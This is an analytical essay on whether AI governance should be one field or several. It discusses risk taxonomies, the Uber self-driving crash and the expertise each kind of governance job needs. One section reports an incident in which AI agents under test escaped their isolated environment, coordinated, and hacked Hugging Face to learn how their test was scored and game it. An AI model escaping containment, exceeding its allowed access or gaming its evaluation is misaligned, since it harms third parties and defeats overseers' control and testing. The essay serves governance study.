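# Should AI governance be one field or several?

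## What does AI governance cover, and what would splitting it mean?

AI governance covers the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the study of how to make those arrangements good. Examples include a company's rule about when it may release a new model, a law on software that screens job applicants, and a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. People who work on AI governance come from law, political science, economics, philosophy and computer science, and the harms they worry about range from telephone fraud to nuclear war. This breadth has led some of them to ask whether AI governance is one field. Here, a field means a community with shared questions, training, outlets and funding. A subfield is a specialised part of a field that shares some training, outlets or institutions with the rest.

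### Dafoe's two definitions

Much of the vocabulary comes from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the essay *AI governance*, Dafoe (2020) described the subject as how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI. More concretely, he wrote that it concerns how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. The essay was written for the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

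Dafoe gives a more careful definition in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of the 2022 *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, with a descriptive half and a normative half. The descriptive half refers to the norms, laws and institutions that shape AI. The normative half is the aspiration that they lead to good decisions, meaning ones that are effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. A researcher who documents how a company's board approves a release is working on the descriptive half, while one who argues that an outsider should be able to veto the release is working on the normative half. Dafoe also insists that governance includes much more than what governments do, such as professional norms and company practices.

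Both halves of the pairing appeared before the handbook, in slides from a Dafoe talk that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted, though the list of virtues did not yet include "safe". The pairing is useful for asking whether AI governance is one field or several, because two people can study the same institutions while disagreeing about what those institutions are for.

### AI safety, AI ethics and the three kinds of risk

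AI governance is easy to confuse with two neighbouring fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety is mainly technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and avoid severe harm. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the present social harms of AI. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both have older roots in safety engineering and the philosophy of technology but began to take their current shape only in the mid-2010s.

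The border with safety is the clearer of the two. In the research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) assigned safety the technical questions of how AI is built, and governance the institutions and contexts in which it is built and used. The agenda still has a chapter on AI safety, including what safety research implies for governance, since people who design institutions for AI safety need some idea of how hard it is to make AI safe.

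Ethics is harder to separate from governance, because many of its remedies are institutional. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers as treating alignment (getting AI to act on the right values) as a problem of control, and ethics researchers as treating it as a problem of justice. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look for a social arrangement that has carried old inequities into the system. The ethics researchers' diagnosis naturally leads to calls for regulation, which any definition of governance includes.

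Researchers in AI safety, ethics and governance would emphasize different questions about a program that ranks job applicants. A safety researcher might ask whether it has learned to predict who will be a good employee or only to imitate whatever scored well in training. An ethics researcher might ask which applicants it disadvantages and who is accountable to them. A governance researcher would want to know what law, audit or purchasing rule would make the employer find and fix either problem.

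AI governance also sorts its subject by the way harm comes about. The usual scheme has three parts, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, set it out when most analysts were using only the first two:

- Misuse risk is the risk that people use AI to cause harm, most clearly when they intend it, as when a fraudster uses generated messages to trick someone out of their savings.
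- Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something.
- Structural risk is the risk of harm from incentives, competition or social change that altering one actor's behaviour would not prevent, as when publishers each adopt AI to keep up with their rivals and young writers find fewer first jobs.

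Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accidents and structural harms by the change that would have averted the harm. Misuse might be averted by changing the wrongdoer's motives or access, and an accident by making the engineer more careful or competent. With structural harms, there is often no single person whose behavior could be changed to prevent them. For example, if one publisher declined to use AI, the market for junior writers would look much the same.

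A version of the scheme is now in official use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include risks to labour markets and human autonomy. People disagree about how cleanly these categories divide real cases.

### The question in the 2020 forum discussion

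Dafoe's 2020 essay covered a lot under one heading. Besides the three kinds of risk, it described three pictures of what advanced AI might be. The first was superintelligence, a system or a handful of systems with abilities far beyond any human's. The second was an "ecology" of many different AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. The third was AI as a general purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which changes an economy and a society even when no single machine is very intelligent. Dafoe wanted a broad and diverse portfolio of work because nobody knew which picture would matter most.

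A commenter on the essay noted that several kinds of problem, several views of the technology and many ways of acting on it produce a very large number of combinations, and asked why, or even whether, it was helpful to group this set of them as a category. The commenter gave the examples of people handling "Manhattan projects" for superintelligent AI, a reference to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and people writing policy to protect equality in a world where AI is an ordinary general purpose technology. The commenter found it more confusing to group these together than to think about them separately.

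The two cases are further apart than they first look, and a person could spend a whole career on either without meeting anyone who works on the other. The first involves a small number of laboratories and officials, probably some secrecy, and one overriding worry about who controls the result. The second would take many years of work through tax, labour and competition law, affect millions of people, and have no single decisive moment.

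Markus Anderljung, who worked at the same centre as Dafoe, replied on the forum (*All of MarkusAnderljung's Comments + Replies*). Anderljung expected people to specialise as the field grew, but saw value in keeping the broad category for the time being, because the two problems call on overlapping expertise and nobody yet knew which problems were the most pressing. Anderljung conceded that one probably should think about the two cases separately, but thought they could both sit under one umbrella term, with subfields being defined over time to address their differences.

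### The dispute over the definition

The commenter accepted the point about specialising too early but had a more basic complaint, that it was still unclear what the category is. The essay's closest thing to a definition, the sentence about getting humanity through the transition, seemed to the commenter to be another name for the entire AI risk problem. I think that is a fair criticism of the sentence. Technical research on keeping a system under control is plainly part of getting through the transition, so the sentence covers all of AI safety as well. The criticism is weaker against Dafoe's follow-up about decisions and institutions, which leaves the inner workings of AI systems to others.

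The commenter then suggested, as a fallback, that AI governance might just mean "all the non-technical stuff that we need to sort out regarding AI risk". Anderljung called this a great first guess and more or less a favourite definition, but granted that negative definitions aren't very satisfactory. Anderljung then offered the descriptive and normative pair as a bit closer to what the commenter wanted, but was unsure whether it came from Dafoe or another researcher, Jade Leung. The commenter was only half persuaded, and still doubted that any positive definition would cover the same set of work.

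That doubt has some basis, since neither definition matches the work people in the field do. Forecasting how fast AI will improve is a substantial topic in the 2018 agenda, but the descriptive definition includes it only as background, because a forecast is neither a norm nor an institution. The negative definition handles technical work badly. If two countries agree to limit some kind of AI training, someone has to invent a way to check that they comply, and that is a technical job that exists only for governance.

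A negative definition can still be useful. Zoologists teach courses on invertebrates, which are grouped together only because they lack a backbone, and this works as long as nobody assumes that studying beetles will explain octopuses. In 2020, "the non-technical work" gave lawyers and economists who were worried about AI a heading to look under, and nobody had to guess the right categories in advance. The commenter granted this. But such a heading can't help a student decide what to learn or give a funder grounds for refusing a proposal, and those needs become more pressing as a field grows.

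### Four meanings of splitting

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "split", which can mean having separate names, separate training and careers, separate research communities and funders, or separate regulators. One of these splits often happens without the others.

The name is the easiest part of a field to split, but different names can refer to the same subject. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary from the Institute for Law & AI, lists a definition of "AI strategy research" that matches Dafoe's 2018 definition of AI governance almost word for word, including the same list of political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. The same name can also cover different work. IAPP's *Key terms for AI governance* (2023), a glossary from a professional association with roots in privacy, has entries for audit, assurance and accountability,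 which are terms used by people who make sure companies follow the rules. They and the readers of Dafoe's essay use "AI governance" for jobs that may have little in common. Even within the scheme of three risks, a shared term can mislead. Bengio and colleagues point out that "systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which is not what they mean by it.

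AI governance can remain one field even if its researchers train and build careers in different disciplines. The 2018 agenda advised individuals to specialise according to comparative advantage, interest and insight, within a single community of researchers. Anderljung has also recommended that people publish in the prestigious journals of their own discipline, which for a student of international relations means *International Organization* or *International Security*. Someone who follows that advice depends on political scientists for promotion but chooses topics from AI governance. Researchers in most interdisciplinary fields are in some version of this position.

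A split does more harm among research communities and funders, as with AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) groups both under "responsible AI", but finds that the two communities prioritise different problems and funding sources. Ethics has had two main conferences of its own since 2018, while safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively to itself, and safety researchers publish much of their work as preprints and blog posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score the papers in a collection of 3,555 on how far each dealt with the other field, and 95.4% were classed as "disengagement". That label is harsher than the measurement justifies, because a paper scores low if it never mentions the other field, and most papers in any field don't mention neighbouring ones.

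Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. However, they sorted authors by keywords, and 51% of the 4,564 with at least two papers fell in between, having used both safety and ethics terms. The published percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole agree to the decimal if one counts only pairs in which both authors belong to a side, which suggests that the calculation left out the in-between group. The two communities may well be separate, but many researchers seem to work in both.

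Competition authorities, tax offices and export-control agencies can each deal with a part of AI without anyone founding a new academic field. Dafoe took that division as given but argued that a research community should work jointly across the policy areas, because they interact and often depend on the same technical developments. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is a single statute with duties for both high-risk applications and powerful general-purpose models, and it has not merged the safety and ethics communities.

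### The three answers on offer

AI governance could be a single field, several fields, or a single field that divides later. Dafoe argues in the handbook chapter for a single field with a broad scope and close internal collaboration, because lessons transfer between problems and the same policy openings often serve several of them. If there were several fields, each would be built around a kind of risk and could set its own training and standards. The commenter's two test cases support this option, though the commenter never proposed it outright. Anderljung favors one field now and subfields later.

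The three answers differ less than they seem to on some meanings of splitting. A defender of the single field can accept specialists and a dozen regulators, and a defender of several fields can keep the common name. They disagree about whether someone studying AI-enabled fraud and someone studying AI and wages should take some of the same courses, submit work to some of the same journals and apply to the same funders. Anderljung's answer also raises a question of timing, because people would need some way to tell when "later" had arrived.

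## Do misuse, accident and structural risks divide the subject cleanly?

Building a separate field around each kind of risk assumes that people can tell the kinds apart. Real cases are often harder to sort than the usual examples, such as fraud committed with AI (misuse), a self-driving car crash (accident) and a shrinking market for young writers (structural). Several of the people who proposed or adopted the categories have said so.

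### The causal chain behind a harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that a harm usually has a long chain of causes, but the misuse and accident views both concentrate on the last link, either the person who abused the system or the system that misbehaved. People then tend to propose remedies that act on the same link, such as writing ethical guidelines for users and engineers or punishing the culprit to deter the next one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this left out many earlier points at which a policymaker could step in.

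Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main illustration is the use of railways before the First World War. The European powers planned to mobilise their armies by rail on interlocking schedules, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Nobody misused the railways, and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but the example doesn't depend on the answer. If a technology could help to cause a war in this way, a scheme that covers only misuse and accidents leaves out a kind of risk.

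They compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the snow, because on a steep enough slope something else would have set it off later.

The structural view involves two questions. One is how AI changes the situation people are in. For example, better data processing might let a country track another country's nuclear submarines, which had been safe because nobody could find them. The country with the submarines would then have a reason to strike early in a crisis, before it lost them. Any resulting war might not involve AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely.

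The other question is how people's circumstances change what they do with AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who expected the United States to pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from machine speed. Work knew that such weapons could have serious accidents. If one did, investigators would find that the immediate cause was a malfunction and an earlier cause was an arms race. Most of the difficulty in sorting risks into the three categories comes from cases like this, where competition or some other pressure leads to a harm that looks like an ordinary accident or misuse.

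### Three readings of the Uber crash

In early 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a pedestrian. The first commentators blamed the car's vision system, which they called "incredibly brittle". If the crash was a technical failure, the natural remedy is better software and more testing before cars go on public roads.

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. But engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The technical explanation is still partly right, because the engineers would have had much less reason to disable the brake if it had been better at telling real obstacles from false alarms.

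The crash can also be read as a bad decision by people who should have known better. A commenter on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by the researchers Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, found it hard to imagine that the engineers hadn't realised the car would be less safe. The commenter thought they had put looking good ahead of safety, perhaps telling themselves that it wouldn't make much difference or that their jobs left them no choice. This reading suggests holding the engineers or the company responsible, and perhaps requiring someone outside the project to approve any decision to disable a safety system.

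Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasize the pressure on the engineers, who wanted to impress a new chief executive. The executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit because its market prospects were poor. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. On this reading, the remedy is to change the incentives for every company at once. Countries usually do this through regulators and courts, which set rules and liability known to all the competitors.

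Liability law addresses both the bad decision and the competitive pressure. A successful lawsuit over the crash would punish the people who disabled the brake and make disabling brakes more expensive for every other company. A government could therefore adopt the right law without deciding which reading of the crash was correct.

The case also shows that asking what would have averted a harm is an ambiguous test. The engineers could probably have prevented this death by leaving the brake on. But replacing them might have done little to prevent similar deaths, because their successors would have had the same boss and the same competitors. The crash therefore looks much more structural when the aim is to reduce crashes of this type than when it is to explain why this pedestrian died.

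### Is "structural" a perspective or a category?

Clarke and Whittlestone wrote their post because they kept getting confused about where structural risk ended. They concluded that "structural" is primarily a perspective one can take on any risk, and that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had intended it that way. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives made people more likely to do something harmful, even if they were competent and meant well.

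On this view, asking what proportion of AI risk is structural makes no more sense than asking what percentage of a cake comes from the oven. Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking instead how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

Several of their examples belong under two headings. Suppose that researchers publish a language model to improve their reputations, and someone else uses it to produce misinformation in bulk. That person is misusing AI, but there is also a structural cause, because the rewards for publishing helped make the model available. They also describe the Uber crash as an accident with structural causes.

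Other examples involve neither malice nor incompetence. AI could make surveillance more rewarding and so erode privacy, or give large companies advantages that lead to monopolies. Competent and well-meaning organisations might also hand increasing control to AI systems because they could not otherwise keep up with rivals doing the same. So some risks are structural in a stronger sense than the Uber crash was. Clarke and Whittlestone allow that someone could define a category of risks where structural causes matter most, as long as they say so and accept that its boundaries are vague.

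In a later comment, one of the two went further and wrote that the whole scheme mostly adds "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". When something goes wrong, the cause may be bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and it is often a complicated mixture. One could call a risk an accident if it was mostly incompetence and structural if it was mostly incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. This is a good objection to counting risks by type, but a weaker objection to using the categories as a checklist. The commenter also advises people to take all three causes into account, which is similar to using a checklist.

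### Krueger's objection to "accident" and "misuse"

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, criticized the older pair of categories, arguing that neither word describes how an AI catastrophe would probably happen. ("X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, and "misuse" suggests that a supervillain caused it. Krueger expected the cause to be recklessness, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit.

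Krueger wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, then immediately recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although the post had warned against that type of claim. The claim is defensible if Krueger meant the vaguer category of risks with especially important structural causes, but it suggests how quickly people who use structural risk as a perspective go back to treating it as a category.

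Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed about what the words imply. He noted that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was more forgiving, because it suggests that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that without the structural framing people would think developers only had to be more careful, and would overlook developers' incentives to be less cautious.

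Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, gave the example of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The presidential commission on it had "accident" in its title but still assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes wanted to keep a word for AI doing things its designers never wanted, because newcomers tend to assume that any warning about AI is about bad people using it, even after many explanations. Krueger replied that a known side effect is not an accident.

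Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse make a poor dichotomy for existential risk, and gave an example that fits neither. Two countries fight a war with advanced AI on both sides, and humanity dies in the crossfire, even though the systems work as the generals intend and neither country need be malicious.

Much of this argument comes from using the word "accident" to answer two different questions. Byrnes used it to mean that a machine did something its designers didn't want, while Krueger took it as a judgement about how far the designers were to blame. An AI system can do something its designers never wanted but had good reason to expect.

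### The legal scale from intent to accident

Lawyers distinguish more degrees of blame than "misuse" and "accident" do. A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing a five-step scale from the law, and Krueger's post includes a slide on the same subject. The table applies the commenter's five steps to a hypothetical case in which a manager disables a car's emergency brake and the car then kills someone.

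| Step | What the person wanted or knew | The manager who disables the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted the harm | Wants the victim dead |
| Oblique intent | Knew the harm would follow as a side effect | Wants a smoother ride and knows that someone will die |
| Recklessness | Knew there was a chance of harm | Knows that someone might die and goes ahead |
| Negligence | Should have known there was a chance | Never considers it, though a careful manager would have |
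| Accident | Could not have been expected to know | Has good evidence that a backup brake works, but it has a hidden fault |

Misuse most clearly covers the top of this table, and "accident" in Krueger's sense covers only the bottom row. Krueger's careless developers belong in the rows between, and Uber's engineers probably do too, though whether those engineers were reckless or negligent depends on what they knew. The law is more complicated than this. Courts generally call people reckless only if the risk they took was unreasonable, which is why a surgeon can operate knowing that the patient might die.

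The scale grades one person at a time, so it has no row for incentives. It might help a court decide what to do about Uber's engineers, but it can't explain why engineers at several companies would make the same choice. Competitive pressure is one reason so many people might end up in the middle rows.

### How current schemes draw the lines

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define misuse by what people do (deliberately use AI to cause harm), malfunctions by what the system does, and systemic risks by how widely society has adopted the technology. Because each category has a different test, one event can easily meet two of them. Bengio and colleagues describe the categories as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive.

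Manipulation is a good example. Bengio and colleagues place it under malicious use, and much of their discussion concerns people who use AI to deceive others. But they also cover companion apps that foster psychological dependence because their makers optimised them to hold users' attention, which may happen without anyone intending harm. In the same few pages, they mention that manipulative content could erode public trust in information, a systemic effect, and that AI systems might use manipulation to escape human control, which they class as a malfunction.

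"Systemic" is also narrower than "structural". It covers the effects of AI on society, such as lost jobs, but not the effects of competition on how people build AI. Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed ahead of safety, but they treat it as something that makes risks harder to manage, not as a category of risk. Google DeepMind, by contrast, uses four risk areas and puts misaligned AI and honest mistakes in separate ones.

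*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to organize these risks, replaces the three categories with three questions about each risk: did a human or an AI system cause the harm, was it intentional, and did it come before or after the system was deployed? It collected 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and could code 1,480 of them this way. It attributed 42% of those to AI systems and 38% to humans, and most of the rest were unclear or came from the interaction between the two. It coded 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. For about 30%, the source framework did not make the intention clear.

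These figures describe what people have written about AI, and they change as the collection changes. MIT's business school, Sloan, reported 51% for AI systems and 34% for humans from an earlier version. The change since then does not show that AI has become less to blame.

Separating the questions helps because it allows for combinations that the words "misuse" and "accident" hide. Slattery and colleagues count a harm as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, so an employer who automates jobs knowing that people will be out of work would presumably be causing intentional harm, even without malice. An AI system can also cause harm intentionally in this sense.

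Slattery and colleagues' causal coding has no entry for incentives, though. Competition appears in a second classification, by subject, as one of 24 subdomains alongside topics such as environmental harm. They also acknowledge that they haven't tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way. Until someone does, it is hard to know how far better definitions would reduce the disagreement over categories.

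### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents got out of a test environment that should have had no internet access. Breaking in like this would normally be a crime if a person did it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could fool the scoring system. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside the task. Two of the investigators came from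 METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third from the safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the company's own investigation or its planned fixes, so their findings are better evidence about the agents than about the company's conduct.

The break-in is not misuse as the field defines it, because no person was using AI to cause harm. But to Hugging Face it was much like any other intrusion, involving stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its software. The company would have needed many of the same defences against human hackers.

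The incident does meet the definition of an accident, since the agents behaved in ways their makers did not intend. OpenAI took roughly this view in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the event a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company responded with stricter isolation of its tests, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and tougher alignment requirements during development.

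California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, thinks the humans deserve more attention. He sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, and to do so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

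The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped in the preceding weeks. Legally, a company that ignores a warning is reckless, while one that misses it may only be negligent. OpenAI's own account gives some support to the charge that it missed the signs. According to the company, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related incident in early July did not grasp the significance. In its technical report, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

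The remedies sought in the lawsuit follow from this reading. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

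OpenAI's reply to the lawsuit suggests that the risk is structural. A spokesperson told Boone that California appeared to be singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. If the problem is common to the major labs, reforming OpenAI alone would leave much of the risk in place, and a rule on how every company must contain its tests would reduce it more.

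But the fact that several companies had the same problem doesn't show that competition caused it. They may train their models in similar ways and get similar faults, which would make the common cause technical. Smalley reports Bonta's statement that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth ahead of safety, and this is closer to the pressure in the Uber case. But a company can change its culture, and stronger evidence for a structural cause would be that companies that slowed down had lost out to competitors. A structural explanation is also convenient for a defendant, for the reason Shah gave.

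Under Slattery and colleagues' coding, the break-in would probably count as a harm that AI caused intentionally and before deployment. This description is more informative than "accident", but it leaves out OpenAI's choices and the pressures behind them.

### What overlap implies for dividing the field

Fields can be separate even when they study the same cases. A heart attack may concern a surgeon, an epidemiologist who studies which neighbourhoods have the most heart attacks, and an economist who works on tobacco taxes. They have different training and publish in different journals, and their fields function well enough despite the overlap. A perspective can be as good a basis for a field as a category, so people could still build a field around structural risk even if Clarke and Whittlestone are right about the word "structural".

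The overlap is a reason not to give each case to a single field. If only specialists in computer vision had looked into the Uber crash, they might have spent their time improving a part of the car that had worked. Specialists in AI accidents would probably recommend better isolation after the Hugging Face break-in, and might never ask why several companies had been running risky tests at the same time. Separate fields would need a way to pass cases to one another, and the people in each would need to know enough about the others to recognise when to do it.

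Structural risk would also make an awkward field. Work on how AI affects nuclear stability or wages could stand largely on its own, because those harms don't require an AI system to fail or anyone to abuse one. But work on how competition affects AI developers would depend on cases of accident and misuse studied in other fields. Someone who wanted to know whether commercial pressure contributed to the break-in would need the engineers' account of what failed and the lawyers' account of who knew about it. If the subject has a natural dividing line, it may run through the structural category.

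How much this matters depends on how common mixed cases are, and the examples here are not representative. Zwetsloot and Dafoe chose the Uber crash because it was mixed, and the Hugging Face break-in drew attention partly because it was strange. A scam in which a criminal clones a relative's voice to ask for money is much closer to plain misuse, and an expert on such scams could probably do good work for years without studying competition between AI companies.

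## How much expertise do the three kinds of risk share?

Specialists in one kind of risk might learn things that help with the others, even if they rarely work on the same cases. In the 2020 forum discussion, Anderljung gave this as the first reason to keep AI governance as one field.

### The nuclear weapons example

Anderljung expected that thinking about "Manhattan projects" for superintelligent AI would build knowledge and intuitions that also applied to AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology. For example, a researcher might study how governments developed and deployed earlier powerful technologies, such as nuclear weapons.

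The commenter didn't find this obvious. Nuclear history is clearly relevant to a secret state project, since the analogy comes from one, but it seemed to offer little to someone worried about inequality. The commenter was picturing many companies developing AI systems that interact, which is very different from a discrete technology like the bomb.

Anderljung replies that subfields could develop under one umbrella term. This is a reasonable position on the name, but two subjects can share a name without sharing any expertise. The reply therefore gives up part of the original argument, which offered shared expertise as a reason for having an umbrella term.

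The objection is strongest when applied to facts, since very little about the bomb would help anyone decide how to tax companies that automate their offices. Methods carry over better. Someone who has used archives to work out why officials approved a weapon may be quicker to see why a company's board approved a product. But a historian of Britain's nineteenth-century factory laws would have learned the same methods, along with facts much more relevant to inequality. The example therefore supports employing historians more than it supports having everyone study nuclear weapons.

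### The experts each kind of risk needs

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that people worried about misuse wanted lessons from other dual-use fields, such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can serve peaceful or harmful ends. People worried about accidents looked to machine-learning scientists and engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join them, because many of these scholars spend their careers studying how outcomes like segregation and war can happen without anyone necessarily wanting them. Few social scientists outside economics had paid much attention to AI.

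They expected social scientists new to the field to need technical experts' help in understanding what AI systems could do and what would follow from it. Dafoe's 2020 essay, which the Future of Humanity Institute also published, makes a similar point about policy advice. An adviser needs expertise in a specific policy area, such as competition or international security, and in the relevant technical matters. Advisers would differ in their policy expertise but might need much the same technical expertise.

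British government bodies now employ people for some of this work, and their job descriptions show in more detail what expertise it requires. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advert, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, is for someone to help test whether AI models could assist in biological attacks. Two of the seven main requirements are plainly about biology: deep knowledge of virology or microbiology, and experience of assessing how people might misuse biological tools. The other five are credibility with technical researchers, empirical judgement, discretion, clear communication and an ability to work across disciplines. The virologist doesn't have to be a machine-learning researcher, but must know enough to discuss the design of a test with one. The same team's general call for candidates, *Expression of Interest*, also invites chemists, software engineers and specialists in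 experimental design.

The skills for investigating an AI system's failure are less settled. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI called for companies to report the chain of events behind an incident and analyse its root causes. But the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to use, and existing incident databases did not systematically record what an investigator would need. An investigator would therefore have to understand AI agents well enough to decide which records to ask for.

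Planning for job losses requires a different group of people. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to answer many of the most important policy questions. The government had set up a unit on AI and the future of work to help provide that evidence, using better data and advice from technical and industry experts. Civil Service World's *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched* describes a panel that also includes trade unions and academics. The unit is now part of a new institute that employs economists, analysts and specialist researchers alongside civil servants, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute*.

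Professions and methods don't always match, either. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) proposes studying harms that arise from interactions among companies, users and regulators by mapping those interactions, building causal models and running simulations. These methods would be more familiar to many engineers than to most historians.

### What would a common core contain?

People in all three lines of work would benefit from some knowledge of how developers train and test AI models. A virologist needs it to judge whether a model can reason correctly about a laboratory procedure or has only produced a plausible description of it. A labour economist needs it to tell an impressive demonstration from a system an employer could rely on every day.

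Law and institutions would be a second part of the core. An investigator has to know who can force a company to hand over its records, and someone planning for job losses has to know which department pays for retraining. The core would also cover how companies and states behave, especially when they have rivals. A rule on testing models for dangerous biological knowledge may fail if companies can avoid it by moving the work abroad, and a tax on automation could fail for the same reason.

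How long this expertise takes to learn also matters. In a survey by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reported in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), several respondents said that a short course or a fellowship could give talented people, or people with one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. The organisation chose the 38 respondents because they ran what it considered top organisations working on advanced AI, so their answers may not hold for a labour ministry or a trade union.

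If the respondents are right, the shared core is a weaker argument for a single field than it first appears. Three separate fields could each teach their students a few months of machine learning, just as physics and economics are separate fields whose students all learn calculus.

Knowledge of institutions probably takes longer to acquire. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Those who spoke about governance jobs said that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how officials make policy. People learn much of this only by working in or near government. MATS acknowledges that it held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and that it collected impressions, not statistics.

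This slower part of the core also transfers less well between countries. Someone who has learned how to get a bill through the US Congress would have to relearn much of it in Brussels, but could probably use the same knowledge in Washington for bills on biosecurity and unemployment insurance. For some jobs, then, the expertise needed may depend more on the country than on the kind of risk.

### A calculation for three jobs

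One way to measure shared expertise is to list the skills that two jobs need, then divide the number they share by the total number of distinct skills. Statisticians call this the Jaccard index. If two jobs need five skills each and share two, there are eight distinct skills (five plus five, minus the two counted twice), so the overlap is 2/8, or 25%.

The table lists five skills for each of three jobs. The lists are illustrative, though the first draws on the virologist advert. The left-hand column gives a broader name for the skills in each row.

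| Broad name | Assessing biological misuse | Investigating an AI system's failure | Planning for job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Virology | Machine learning | Labour economics |
| Analysing evidence | Designing tests of AI models | Designing tests of AI models | Analysing employment statistics |
| Working out causes and effects | Judging what an attacker could do in practice | Tracing a fault through logs and code | Forecasting which tasks AI will take over |
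| Rules and institutions | Rules on secret material | Liability law | Benefits and retraining policy |
| Communication | Briefing officials | Briefing officials | Briefing officials |

The misuse assessor and the failure investigator both design tests of AI models and brief officials, so they share two of the eight skills their jobs require, or 25%. The planner shares only the briefing of officials with each of them, which is one skill of nine, or 11%. The three jobs together require twelve distinct skills, and all three share one of them, or 8%.

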